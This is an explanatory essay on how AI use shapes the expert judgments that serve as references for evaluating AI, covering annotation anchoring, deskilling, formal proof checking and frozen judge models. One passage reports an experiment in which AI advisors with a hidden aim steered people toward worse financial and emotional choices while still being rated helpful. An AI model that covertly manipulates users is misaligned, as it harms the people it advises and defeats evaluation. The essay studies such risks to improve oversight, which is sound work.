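In the trial, coin flips gave different analysts different agents, so the influence went in both directions. In ordinary work, many experts use the same model. KIberblick reports that when the agent had no instructions to take sides, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Experts who all worked with that agent would tend to drift in the same direction.

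Suppose experts are evenly divided on a large set of such choices, and one model favours option A in half of them and option B in the rest. Without the model, two experts agree half the time, and Krippendorff's alpha is 0. If each expert follows the model 86 per cent of the time, two of them agree in 0.86² + 0.14² = 76 per cent of cases, and alpha rises to 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52, even though nobody has learned which option is better. Shared wear on the kilogram's working standards went unnoticed, but it didn't improve the agreement statistics as a shared AI model does. 凤凰网 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus and include AI safety reviews among the work it could affect.

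If the model that influences the raters is also the one they are supposed to check, their judgments drift toward its output. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labelled transcripts with and without a language model's suggestions. Their labels matched the model's 43.9 per cent of the time when they worked alone and 71.5 per cent when they saw the suggestions. The model's measured accuracy also rose, although the model had not changed.

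*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found the same effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers, two models and two sets of texts. The model's suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against those labels, its F1 score was as much as 0.56 higher for some categories than when they used labels from people who had worked without suggestions. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds.) A company can inflate a model's score in the same way without meaning to, if it asks staff to approve the model's labels and later uses the approved labels as its reference.

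A simple formula describes the damage. Suppose a rater's final score is a mixture of her own opinion and the judge's score, with a weight *f* on the judge's. Then

observed gap = (1 − *f*) × true gap

where each gap is the judge's score minus the human one. If the judge is half a point too generous and *f* is 0.6, the study finds a gap of 0.2 points. An evaluator who subtracts 0.2 from every score leaves three-fifths of the error in place. The same thing happens over time. If the judge becomes stricter and the raters follow it part of the way, a company that relabels its anchor items will record some of the judge's drift as a change in what people want.

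Suggestions sometimes do less harm than this. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reported that suggestions from mediocre models saved time and raised agreement in one of two fields, with negligible bias. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggestions agreed more and were more accurate, and they corrected many of the model's errors. Both studies used much weaker models than today's. In the 2019 study, people accepted fewer suggestions from the worse-performing models, so better models may well have more influence. Comparisons across years are rough, though, because the tasks differed.

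Experts may still be influenced by AI even when they rate without it. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists rated AI-generated ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel, when the ideas resembled their own earlier work. If scientists increasingly develop their own work with AI, more AI ideas will resemble that work and get higher ratings for feasibility and likely truth. This is an inference from the finding, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

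People can also misjudge the quality of the advice itself. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI advisor. Some advisors had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and they moved people's preferences towards it by as much as 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Yet in the financial scenarios, 86.8 per cent of people called one such advisor helpful, and 78.9 per cent said the same of another that also used known persuasion techniques, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral advisor. In the emotional scenarios, the gap between the neutral advisor and the misleading one without those techniques was less than one point. An evaluation of helpfulness that relied on those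 ratings would have given a harmful system a nearly perfect score.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

When a rater admits that she can't judge an item, the evaluator learns something about the limits of the reference. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested in five experiments whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Their 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model would usually get wrong, so that people couldn't gain by trusting it.

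In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. The table gives the share of questions people declined to answer.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
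| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | On request, prerecorded | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request, prerecorded | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, prerecorded | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People also became more confident with AI, even though they were less accurate. With no money at stake, those without AI answered 27.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 9.2 per cent for those with AI. Some people must therefore have given up correct answers they would have reached alone. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

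Having money at stake helped a little. In the experiments where people could choose whether to consult the AI, they did so less often when a mistake would cost them money. But in the fourth experiment, people who saw the advice and had money at stake answered 14 per cent of the questions correctly and about 79 per cent incorrectly. They lost about 6.5 cents per question, though they could have declined every question and lost nothing. Those without AI lost less than one cent per question.

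The participants were members of the public answering trivia, so the figures don't carry over to specialists. Marcoccia and colleagues also made the advice wrong almost every time, and didn't test whether advice that is usually right reduces declining as much. The work is still relevant to AI evaluation because evaluators recruit raters from the same kind of pool. Most participants came through Prolific, as Petrova and Burden's raters did. If raters had AI to hand, a low number of "can't judge" answers may only mean that they always had something to write, and not that they found the task manageable, as an evaluator would normally conclude.

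### Doctors working without their AI

AI influences what experts conclude, but it may not reduce their skill. The best-known evidence that it does comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The doctors had it on some days and not on others. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures for procedures without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 10.5.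 After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before the system arrived.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that every doctor had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. But a before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused it. The review points out that detection could have changed with the season, a general trend, or the mix of patients. The mix is a particular worry because, once the AI arrived, only some patients had procedures with it. If higher-risk patients got the AI more often, doctors would have found fewer adenomas in the rest without losing any skill. The interval may also be too narrow. It matches a simple calculation that treats all 1,443 procedures as independent, and if some of the 19 doctors changed much more than others, the real uncertainty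 is larger.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before the AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

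| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps than at the start and five found more, which is about what chance would produce.

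This result doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent interval for the change in the odds of detection runs from a fall of 24 per cent to a rise of 12 per cent. A 24 per cent fall in the odds would take their detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last period, and one did only 14. The trial had no control group, so the experience doctors gained over the two years could have offset a loss caused by using the AI.

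The two studies also measured different things. The Polish study measured unaided performance in doctors who still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian study measured it in doctors who had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is removed. If so, a doctor's verdicts depend on whether she has used AI in recent weeks, which an evaluator could at least record. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. The evidence so far makes it plausible, but far from established, that AI weakens experts' unaided performance, at least for a time.

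Longer reliance may do more lasting damage. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Learning to program with AI

Studies of programmers mostly test whether people acquire a skill, and unlike the colonoscopy studies, many assign AI at random. In a trial by researchers at Anthropic, which Lenharo also reports, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group did especially badly on questions that required finding errors in code, the skill most needed to check an AI system's code.

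*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar split between output and learning among 55 students. Those with AI scored 0.89 on the coding task, against 0.69 for those without, but did worse on a quiz about their own work. Two days later, 41 per cent of them couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The gap was present at the end of the session and did not widen, so the students with AI seem to have taken in less initially rather than forgotten faster. However, recalling a line of code is a narrow test of skill, and a good programmer may not try to remember one.

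Other trials found no harm. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes one in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 practised programming. Those with an AI code generator did better during practice, and overall the groups did not differ significantly in tests without it, either immediately or a week later. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that the practice ran over ten sessions, longer than the single coding tasks in the other two trials. With 69 children, the trial could still have missed a modest gain or loss.

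*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning in programming* (2026) found that AI assistants made programmers moderately more productive, but that significant gains in learning appeared only where students could still use the AI in the test. Such a test measures what the student and the AI can do together, so it would be a poor way to choose experts for a reference.

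AI may help people who use it to practise more and harm those who use it to practise less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, stronger signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower growth in skill. This association did not hold for users who had appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. Among those who joined Codeforces in the AI era and reached one of these contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a larger shift towards AI was associated with better performance without it. But they had to qualify by showing their own skill, so the group excludes anyone who had used AI instead of practising. A test without AI can apparently identify people who have used it and still learned, so evaluators who need skilled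 raters don't have to limit their search to people who avoid AI.

### Whether fewer juniors learn the trade

Even if today's experts keep their skills, someone has to replace them when they retire. Most experts learned by doing simpler work under supervision, and AI now does much of that work. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the study of accountants, told Lenharo that the next generation of programmers may lack a good understanding of the foundations of coding if they don't get hands-on experience.

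*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than they did before AI agents took on more work. By August 2026, the agents' interactive working hours outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. Hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment and put less weight on technical knowledge of a field. That may suit the company, but it is looking for people who already have judgment while offering proportionally fewer of the junior jobs in which people used to acquire it.

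Juniors who do get jobs may learn differently. Deseret News (2025) quotes a senior engineer at Anthropic as saying that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often". The engineer added that AI often answers those questions faster and better. Juniors may therefore be learning the technical material sooner but seeing less of how a senior colleague weighs a decision.

This is weak evidence of a general decline in training. It comes from one unusual company, and the number of junior posts could have grown even as their share fell, if total hiring rose enough. It also isn't evidence about medicine or law, where professional bodies control much of the training.

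The delay between a fall in new trainees and a fall in experts is a reason to track trainee numbers. Suppose a field has 900 experts who each serve for 30 years, so that 30 retire every year and are replaced by 30 trainees who started ten years earlier. If the number of new trainees halves in 2026 and stays there, the field will still have 900 experts in 2036, but it will then lose 15 a year and have 750 in 2046. An evaluator who counted only qualified experts would see no decline for the first decade, and replacements recruited after that would take another decade to train.

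### Work that the judge cannot follow

An expert can judge some work that she could not have produced. Checking that one number divides another is easier than finding the divisor, and many people who can't write a good novel can recognise one. But this ability has limits, and the work of AI systems is reaching them in several fields.

Suppose an expert reviews 1,000 answers from each of two systems. The newer system makes half as many errors, but its errors are harder to spot and its correct answers harder to follow:

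| | Answers with a real flaw | Flawed answers she rejects | Sound answers she rejects | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 (5%) | 200 |
| Newer system | 100 | 30 (30%) | 135 (15%) | 165 |

The expert's rejection rate falls only from 20 to 16.5 per cent, although real flaws have halved. Four in five of the answers she rejected from the older system were really flawed, compared with fewer than one in five from the newer system. The expert herself hasn't changed and would score just as well as before on the old answers, so anchor items from the older system can't reveal the problem.

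In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied people using an agent to work beyond their expertise. Twenty professionals with varying knowledge of data science used the same agent on an assessment that a large American company gives to job applicants, and described their thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. A sample of 20 is enough to suggest these patterns but too small to measure them. The study still helps explain why experience offered so little protection in the trial of causal-inference analysts. An expert can catch an invalid solution by examining it, but even a highly skilled one will find no error in a defensible choice.

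In the analysts' trial, experts working without AI were also much less accurate. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws of method or coding in 55 per cent of their analyses, compared with 6 per cent of those done with AI. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. If an evaluator had compared an agent's work with the analyses done without AI, more than half of those reference analyses would have been seriously flawed. Checking a finished analysis may be easier than producing one, so these experts could be better judges than the 55 per cent suggests. Still, an evaluator can't assume that an expert free of AI influence is the more accurate reference.

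Theoretical computer science conferences are already dealing with this problem. Uriel Feige, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that work done almost entirely by AI and comparable in quality to papers at the major conferences is becoming more common. One of those conferences, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), responded with experimental rules for 2027. STOC's reason, given in *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

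The new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to present and be visible. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

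The video tests the author's understanding rather than the paper's quality. A proof can be correct and important even if the person who submitted it explains it badly. A good talk doesn't show that the proof is right, and a determined author could rehearse an explanation written by a model, since nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. The rule is easier to justify if the problem is that reviewers can't follow the paper. An author who understands the proof can help them follow it, and authors who don't understand their papers may decide not to submit them.

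The rules also address a shortage of time. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, about twice the roughly 800 submitted in each of the previous two years. The programme committee has 99 members, or one for every 17 papers. Experts can become scarce without losing any skill, because there is more for them to judge. The same thing has happened inside Anthropic, where Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The videos are a modest burden by comparison, since each committee member would need between 6 and 8 hours if the members divided them up and watched each one once.

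Under STOC's call for papers, reviewers may also use language models if the authors consent. The committee expects them to use the models "to support, not replace, their judgment" and to describe in each review how they did so. This may be the only practical way to review so many difficult papers, and a model may well catch errors that a reviewer would miss. But it makes the reviews somewhat less independent, particularly if authors and reviewers consult the same model about what makes a result important. In the analysts' trial, 15 per cent of the experts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. STOC will ask its reviewers directly, which should produce fuller answers, but reviewers can report only the influence they have noticed.

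## What could serve as the reference when experts are scarce

Asking reviewers how they used AI helps only while there are enough competent reviewers. An evaluator who expects a shortage could rely on five other references.

| Reference | What stays fixed | How it can go wrong | What it cannot judge | Main cost | Shortage it eases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of verdicts with reasons | Old items, verdicts and reasons | It preserves old errors | New kinds of work | Expert time at the start | Experts free of AI influence |
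| Maintained panel | Members' skill and independence | Members lose touch with normal practice | Large volumes, or work beyond their ability | Regular paid practice | Experts who are both skilled and independent |
| Real outcomes | What happened | Other causes affect the outcome | Which outcomes matter most | Waiting and follow-up | Experts who can follow the work |
| Formal proofs and tests | The formal statement or test | The statement isn't what people meant | Anything nobody can state formally | Writing and checking the statement | Experts who can follow the work |
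| Frozen model | The model and its instructions | It repeats mistakes the experts shared | Criteria on which it never matched experts | Expert labels to validate it | Experts' time |

### Past verdicts and the reasons behind them

Expert judgments recorded before current AI existed are the surest source of judgment it has not influenced. For example, the date on a radiologist's report from 2015 is enough to prove that no chatbot influenced it. Old judgments are most useful when the experts' reasons are recorded too. A verdict that a reply about a child's fever was unsafe offers little guidance on a reply about a rash. If the record adds that the fever reply did not include a question about the child's age, a later rater can check the rash reply for the same fault.

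In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested how well recorded reasons carry over to new people. They work at Forum AI, which builds automatic judges for subjects that need expertise. In several hundred hours of interviews, senior practitioners such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders explained their verdicts on AI outputs. The team turned these reasons into written standards, then gave the standards for news source quality to two experts who hadn't helped write them.

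The two experts agreed well on what type of source an AI system had cited (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83) and less well on whether a government controlled the source (0.69). In a similar test of political neutrality, alpha was 0.72 for whether a reply was neutral and 0.65 for which way it leaned. The second figure is just below the minimum of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues had set. Written reasons seem to convey a concrete standard better than a contested one, though each figure comes from a single pair of experts.

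An archive goes out of date as people start asking AI systems for new things. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65 per cent of their test items from one round to the next and replace the rest, but someone still has to apply the old reasons to the new items.

Archives also preserve mistakes. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, a practice that later research linked to sudden infant death. A judge that matched verdicts from that period would reject the advice paediatricians give now. Recording the reasons for verdicts limits the damage because it shows which belief to check. In this case, doctors feared that a baby lying on its back would choke on vomit.

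Reasons are less useful as evidence of independence, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial presented the agent's arguments as their own. New entries in an archive therefore need a separate record of any AI the experts used. An archive should also keep dissenting verdicts, because the minority may later turn out to be right. At Forum AI, a senior expert settles most disagreements and a majority vote settles the deepest ones. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this hides real ambiguity.

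### A panel that practises without AI

Experts lose their skill when they stop practising, unlike metal standards, which last longest when nobody uses them. A maintained panel, a group of experts whose skill and independence someone deliberately keeps up, therefore has to practise often, with feedback, and serve as the reference rarely. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is sound only where a subject has regularities to learn and the expert has practised for a long time with feedback.

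Other fields already maintain skills deliberately. American pilots can't carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after flight data showed a rise in handling errors. Radiologists in Britain's breast screening programme test themselves on difficult mammograms whose diagnoses are known.

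Olive oil grading is the closest parallel, because a tasting panel's verdict is the official measurement. In the European Union, an oil counts as extra virgin only if it passes chemical tests and a trained panel, usually of eight to twelve tasters, finds some fruitiness and no defects. The International Olive Council checks the panels it recognises by having them taste the same oils.

Recent landings show that a pilot has practised, cases with known diagnoses show whether a radiologist is accurate, and tasting the same oils shows whether panels agree, though not whether they have all shifted together. An evaluator could certify panel members in all these ways, but testing accuracy takes many cases. Suppose each member reviews 50 replies with planted faults and must catch at least 40 to pass. A member who normally catches 90 per cent would fail only about 1 per cent of the time, but one whose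 rate had slipped to 80 per cent would still pass more than half the time. Pooling six members' results gives 300 verdicts, enough to detect such a decline in the panel as a whole.

Keeping a panel away from AI could make the panel unrepresentative. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of six general practitioners, each with three to five years' experience, from one district hospital in Rwanda. The hospital and the Rwanda Biomedical Centre chose them to represent judgment in front-line care. If most front-line doctors come to work with AI, a panel that avoids it will no longer represent them and may not know which questions now come up.

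Panel members may also favour work like their own. In the Rwandan study, the odds of clinicians giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high for answers by fellow clinicians as for answers by AI. None of the models tested showed such a strong preference for answers from its own family. The clinicians may have been responding to real strengths in those answers, but human answers don't always score higher. In a Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, clinicians' answers averaged 2.86 for alignment with medical guidelines, while the models' averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. If an assistant writes better answers than the panel could, a test of panel members has to measure how well they find faults in answers, not how well they write them.

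Rotating its members would keep a panel closer to ordinary practice. Members could serve for three years, with a third replaced each year, and the outgoing and incoming members could score some of the same replies.

The main expense is the time doctors spend practicing without AI. Six doctors who each do this one day a week take up 1.2 full-time posts, not counting the time they spend judging replies, and their patients may lose the benefit of AI on those days. To protect patients, a doctor could instead record her own verdict before seeing the AI's. But she would learn from the AI's answers over time, so her later verdicts would be less independent.

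### What happened afterwards

Outcomes can show whether advice was good even if no expert could follow the reasoning behind it. The simplest case is a forecast, which is usually measured by the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

A single outcome says little about the quality of a forecast. Imagine many events that each have a 70 per cent chance of happening. One forecaster always answers 70 per cent and another, overconfident, always answers 90:

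| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Forecast of 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecaster scores better on 70 per cent of the questions but worse on average. By the formula used earlier for detecting drift, an evaluator would need about 165 independent questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

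Medical outcomes are slower and harder to interpret. If 1 per cent of patients come to serious harm with one version of an assistant and 1.5 per cent with another, a trial needs about 7,700 patients on each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Without random assignment, the comparison can mislead however many patients it includes. If an assistant correctly sends the sickest patients to hospital, they will do worse than those it keeps at home. If the hospital treats them successfully, the referrals may instead look unnecessary.

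Outcomes can't settle questions of value either. A follow-up study can show that a drug adds two months of life and causes severe nausea, but not whether a patient should take it. Someone also has to choose which outcomes to measure, and an assistant that prevents deaths may look no better than others in a study that counts only hospital visits.

Researchers often use a panel's judgment as the reference instead of patient outcomes. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes a planned study in Rwanda in which community health workers record real consultations and a language model assesses the transcripts. Independent general practitioners judge the decisions of both the health workers and the model against a rubric written in advance. This design leaves patients' care unchanged and gives results without a long wait. But because the reference is still the doctors'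 judgment, the study can't reveal a mistake that the doctors share.

### Proofs, tests and the statements they check

In mathematics, a program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, without depending on expert opinion. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it.

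The conjecture concerns formulas that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a number between 0 and 1. PSI compares such a formula to a dial wired to on-off switches. The degree *d* limits how many switches can act as a group, and the variance *v* measures how much the reading varies. A switch's influence is the squared change in the reading when someone flips it, averaged over all settings. Under the theorem, some switch has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however many switches there are. As a result, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

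In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone over it and understood it. Lean protects against hidden gaps in the argument, which had already misled people working on this problem. Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* records that two mathematicians withdrew an earlier proof in 2019 after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma.

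Experts are still needed to check that the formal statement is the one people had in mind, because Lean can't check that. A detail such as the words "however many switches there are" can matter a great deal. A much easier and older result guarantees that with *n* switches and a variance of *v*, at least one switch has an influence of *v*/*n* or more. For a million switches and a variance of 0.1, that minimum is one ten-millionth, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of switches grows. If the formal statement had accidentally allowed the guaranteed minimum to depend on *n*, Lean would have accepted a proof of it, but the result would have had no consequence for quantum computers.

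There is no sign of such a mistake here. Four researchers at Stanford and MIT who had proved a special case in August have studied the proof and written an exposition of it. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the formal version. It also lists a check by Jim Halverson, but Aaronson names Halverson as one of the project's leaders, so his check wasn't independent.

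Formal statements are easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The formal version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the error would come to light. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can be proved. For example, a continuous function on a closed, bounded and non-empty set of real numbers has a highest point, which means that some *x* satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y*. If someone reverses the order and writes that for every *y* there is some *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), the statement becomes trivial, since *x* can be *y* itself. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) warns about such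 reversals, and found some change of meaning in 19 per cent of the formal statements that an automatic translator produced in a pilot study.

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Lean accepted as well formed 87.2 per cent of one AI agent's translations of 227 university-level statements, but two language models agreed that the meaning was right in only 57.7 per cent. The true gap is probably smaller, because these judges sometimes rejected good translations. Newer models do much better. One of the judges accepted 83 per cent of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 per cent of those by GPT-5.2 working in a single attempt.

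Checking a formal statement can be a large job in itself. According to Xena, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. Of the 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but an evaluator who counted every paper with Lean code as verified would be wrong about those.

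One precaution is to agree on the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended "challenge files", which contain the theorem with the proof left blank. People can check such a file once and reuse it for every later proof attempt.

Evaluators also need to be clear about whether they are grading the theorem or the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof in OpenAI's paper. A Lean proof can establish its theorem even if the written proof has a gap, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the written proof is sound still needs someone to read it.

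DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to relying on mechanical checking at all. They argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the attention this requires. Their case is strong where understanding is concerned. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem in computer science, with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost no human had understood it. Their case is weaker on correctness, since Lean can check a proof that nobody has absorbed. Lean is therefore a good reference for whether a result is true, but not for whether it is important or well explained.

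Executable tests have the same strengths and limits. If a test for a sorting program checks only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A person has to notice that the test should also check that the output contains the original items.

### Models frozen when they match the experts

A language model can score far more replies than a panel can. Once a model reproduces expert verdicts, an evaluator can save it with its instructions and keep getting similar verdicts after the experts have retired. The evaluator needs a copy of the model's weights, because a company can withdraw a model that it hosts. In the Rwandan study, repeated runs of the same model agreed closely (weighted kappa averaged 0.90), while pairs of different clinicians averaged 0.32. But a model can be consistently wrong, so evaluators need a way to decide when one is good enough.

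Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose this procedure:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person is closer to the others. A tie counts for both.
3. The model beats that person if its share of items is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance *ε*.
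4. The evaluator repeats this for each person, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompting. A model can pass overall and still fail on particular criteria. On images of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six human annotators overall, but the models generally did well on colour and struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion had an irregular border. Doctors look at both colour and shape when they suspect melanoma.

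The allowance *ε* reflects the cost of human labels, so it is larger for experts (0.2) than for crowd workers (0.1). If an expert matches or beats the model on 85 per cent of items, and the model matches or beats the expert on only 70 per cent, the model would still beat that expert in the test with enough items, because 70 is more than 85 − 20. An allowance this large can be reasonable for someone who needs thousands of cheap labels, but it should be much smaller for a reference that other judges will depend on.

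*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the procedure for collections in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a small group of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10 per cent. If alpha among people is 0.73, as it was for Petrova and Burden's raters, disagreement is 0.27 and alpha may fall by about 0.027. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35 per cent of combinations, or 47 per cent when each used its best prompting method. Whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

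Both tests measure how well a model reproduces what the labellers have in common, including their shared mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels in categories, the best possible judge always gives the majority's answer. If the majority is wrong about a drug, a model that repeats the error scores higher than one that corrects it. Both tests also become easier to pass if the labellers have used the model, because its answers have shaped theirs.

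Goldfarb and colleagues built their automatic judge from the experts' written standards. On new items, its labels closely matched the experts' for source type (F1 0.81), state control (0.97) and neutrality (0.86). Its scores for the sourcing of whole replies were much less reliable. Their rank correlation with the experts' scores was 0.37, and they differed by an average of 12.8 points out of 100. If most replies have similar sourcing, a few wrong labels could change their ranking. This judge would be a safer reference for labelling sources than for ranking AI systems by how well they cite them.

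AI coding agents designed two judges from a short task description. These judges were off by 28 or 29 points, far worse than the expert-guided judge. The comparison shows that the standards were hard to guess, but sources other than expert interviews might still supply them, because the agents saw no expert labels and had only one round of revision.

In Rwanda, Williams and colleagues compared five models' scores with the clinicians' scores for answers to community health workers' questions. They counted a model as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95 per cent probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best single model, matching the clinicians on 4 of 11 criteria. A weighted average of three models matched on 5, but a simple average of all five matched on only 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally too lenient, and GPT-5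 was too harsh.

All the models failed on demographic bias, giving nearly every answer a perfect score although the clinicians saw bias in some. The models also agreed with one another more than with the clinicians (average kappa of 0.53 against 0.22), so an evaluator who relied on agreement between models would have been falsely reassured. These models date from 2025. Newer ones may do better, but someone has to test them on each criterion separately.

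Williams and colleagues point out that a model might disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the truth. Their reference was a consensus between pairs of clinicians, who discussed any scores more than one point apart. The study had no independent measure of correctness. Only outcomes or new medical evidence could show which side was right.

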